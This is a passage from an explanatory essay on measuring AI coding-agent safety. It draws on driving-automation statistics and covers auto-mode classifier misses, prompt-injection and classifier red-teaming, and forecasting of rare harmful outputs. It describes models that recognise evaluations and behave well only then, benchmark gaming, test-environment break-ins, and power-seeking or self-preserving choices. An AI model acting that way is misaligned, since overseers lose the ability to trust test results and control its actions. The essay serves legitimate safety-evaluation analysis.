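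The testers missed 86 percent of the planted commands, while auto mode would have missed 11 percent. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They knew that Anthropic was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. None of their own data was at risk in the test environment, so real users may be more careful.

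Willison (2026), a programmer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant approvals but stresses the 11 percent it missed. Adding a human reviewer would have helped very little, because people refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If the two kinds of error were independent, people would have refused about 16, so people seem more likely to miss the commands that the classifier misses.

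Interruption rates are as ambiguous as drivers' takeovers. Anthropic interprets the rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, while The Decoder, a technology site, concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". Counting interruptions per action instead of per turn could reverse the trend. If new users' turns averaged 10 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 30, new users would interrupt once every 200 actions and experienced users once every 333. Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. In 32 percent of cases users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

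A change of settings can also greatly alter the figures. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, mainly because the software stops to ask for permission less often. The same increase in a carmaker's miles per intervention would seem to show a great advance in driving.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers' own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Some people check the finished work instead, but Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44 percent of 230 code changes by agents were added to established projects without a human reviewer.

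### Why a good record may not last

Developers often replace an agent's model, so most of the evidence about the agent soon concerns an old model. The same happens when they retrain a driving network. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies that developers did not intend) is unlikely in newer ones, but the company acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

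Even a modest change can introduce new errors. The testing firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

The work given to agents is changing as well. Anthropic's February study cites a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By June, METR (2026) reported that agents in a benchmark could recreate complex programs, a job that would take people weeks. The benchmarks differ, but users now have reason to give agents longer jobs with wider access. A clean record on small edits is weak evidence of how safely an agent would manage a company's servers for a week.

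Copies of an agent fail in the same ways, as cars running the same network do, but there can be far more copies than cars. Language models handle billions of queries a day. At one billion, a failure with a one-in-100-million chance per query would happen about ten times a day. Failures may also cluster. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, after a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated models to the internet.

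Some people also look for failures on purpose. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, tried 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. The upper limit on the success rate is 1 in 240 if the attempts were independent, or 1 in 24 if each scenario counts once. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older model. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running a malicious package disguised as a routine part of testing. An attacker who finds a weakness in an agent can use it against every customer, whereas a junction that confuses FSD affects only the cars that drive through it.

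Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them. A driving network receives much the same images on a test drive as on a customer's trip, while an agent can read its instructions and look for signs of an evaluation. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 tests without misbehaving. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its rate of misbehaviour. If the agent recognised 90 percent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 3,000 are informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognised them all, the tests set no limit. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk report. In its break-ins, the models made the opposite error and discounted evidence that their targets were real.

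Counting failures is least useful for the largest harms. American regulators could investigate FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, but a society might not recover from even one catastrophe. An agent could also behave well almost all the time and still be dangerous. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90 percent confident that current AIs do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks rare misbehaviour alone could create more than a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively disagreed in the same discussion, attributing most of the risk to AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals. An average failure rate can't settle this dispute, because they disagree about what the failures would lead to.

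### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test gives more information if researchers measure how close each query came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with extreme value theory, which driving researchers use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the model's output probabilities. Driving researchers can't estimate the chance of a crash at a real junction by repeating the same traffic thousands of times.

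The method ranks the queries by this probability and fits a line to the ten highest, after a transformation. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the fitted relationship is

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds.

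| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Running each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly reveal nothing, but the forecast points to a serious problem at larger scale.

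Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands, probably where the probabilities were tiny.

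They also tested whether 100,000 sets of background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method works when users find new tasks or attackers adapt. They suggest updating the forecast continuously from real use, which would reduce this problem but reveal some failures only after release.

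### A judgement based on limited capability

An agent can also be safe because it is unable to cause a particular harm. A car that could not exceed walking pace might be acceptable even if its network steered badly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

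The three METR researchers based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning is useful for a new model because it does not require a long record of good behaviour. But it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

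Once evaluators can no longer show what a model is unable to do, its developer will need evidence that the model won't cause harm or that safeguards would stop it from doing so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.
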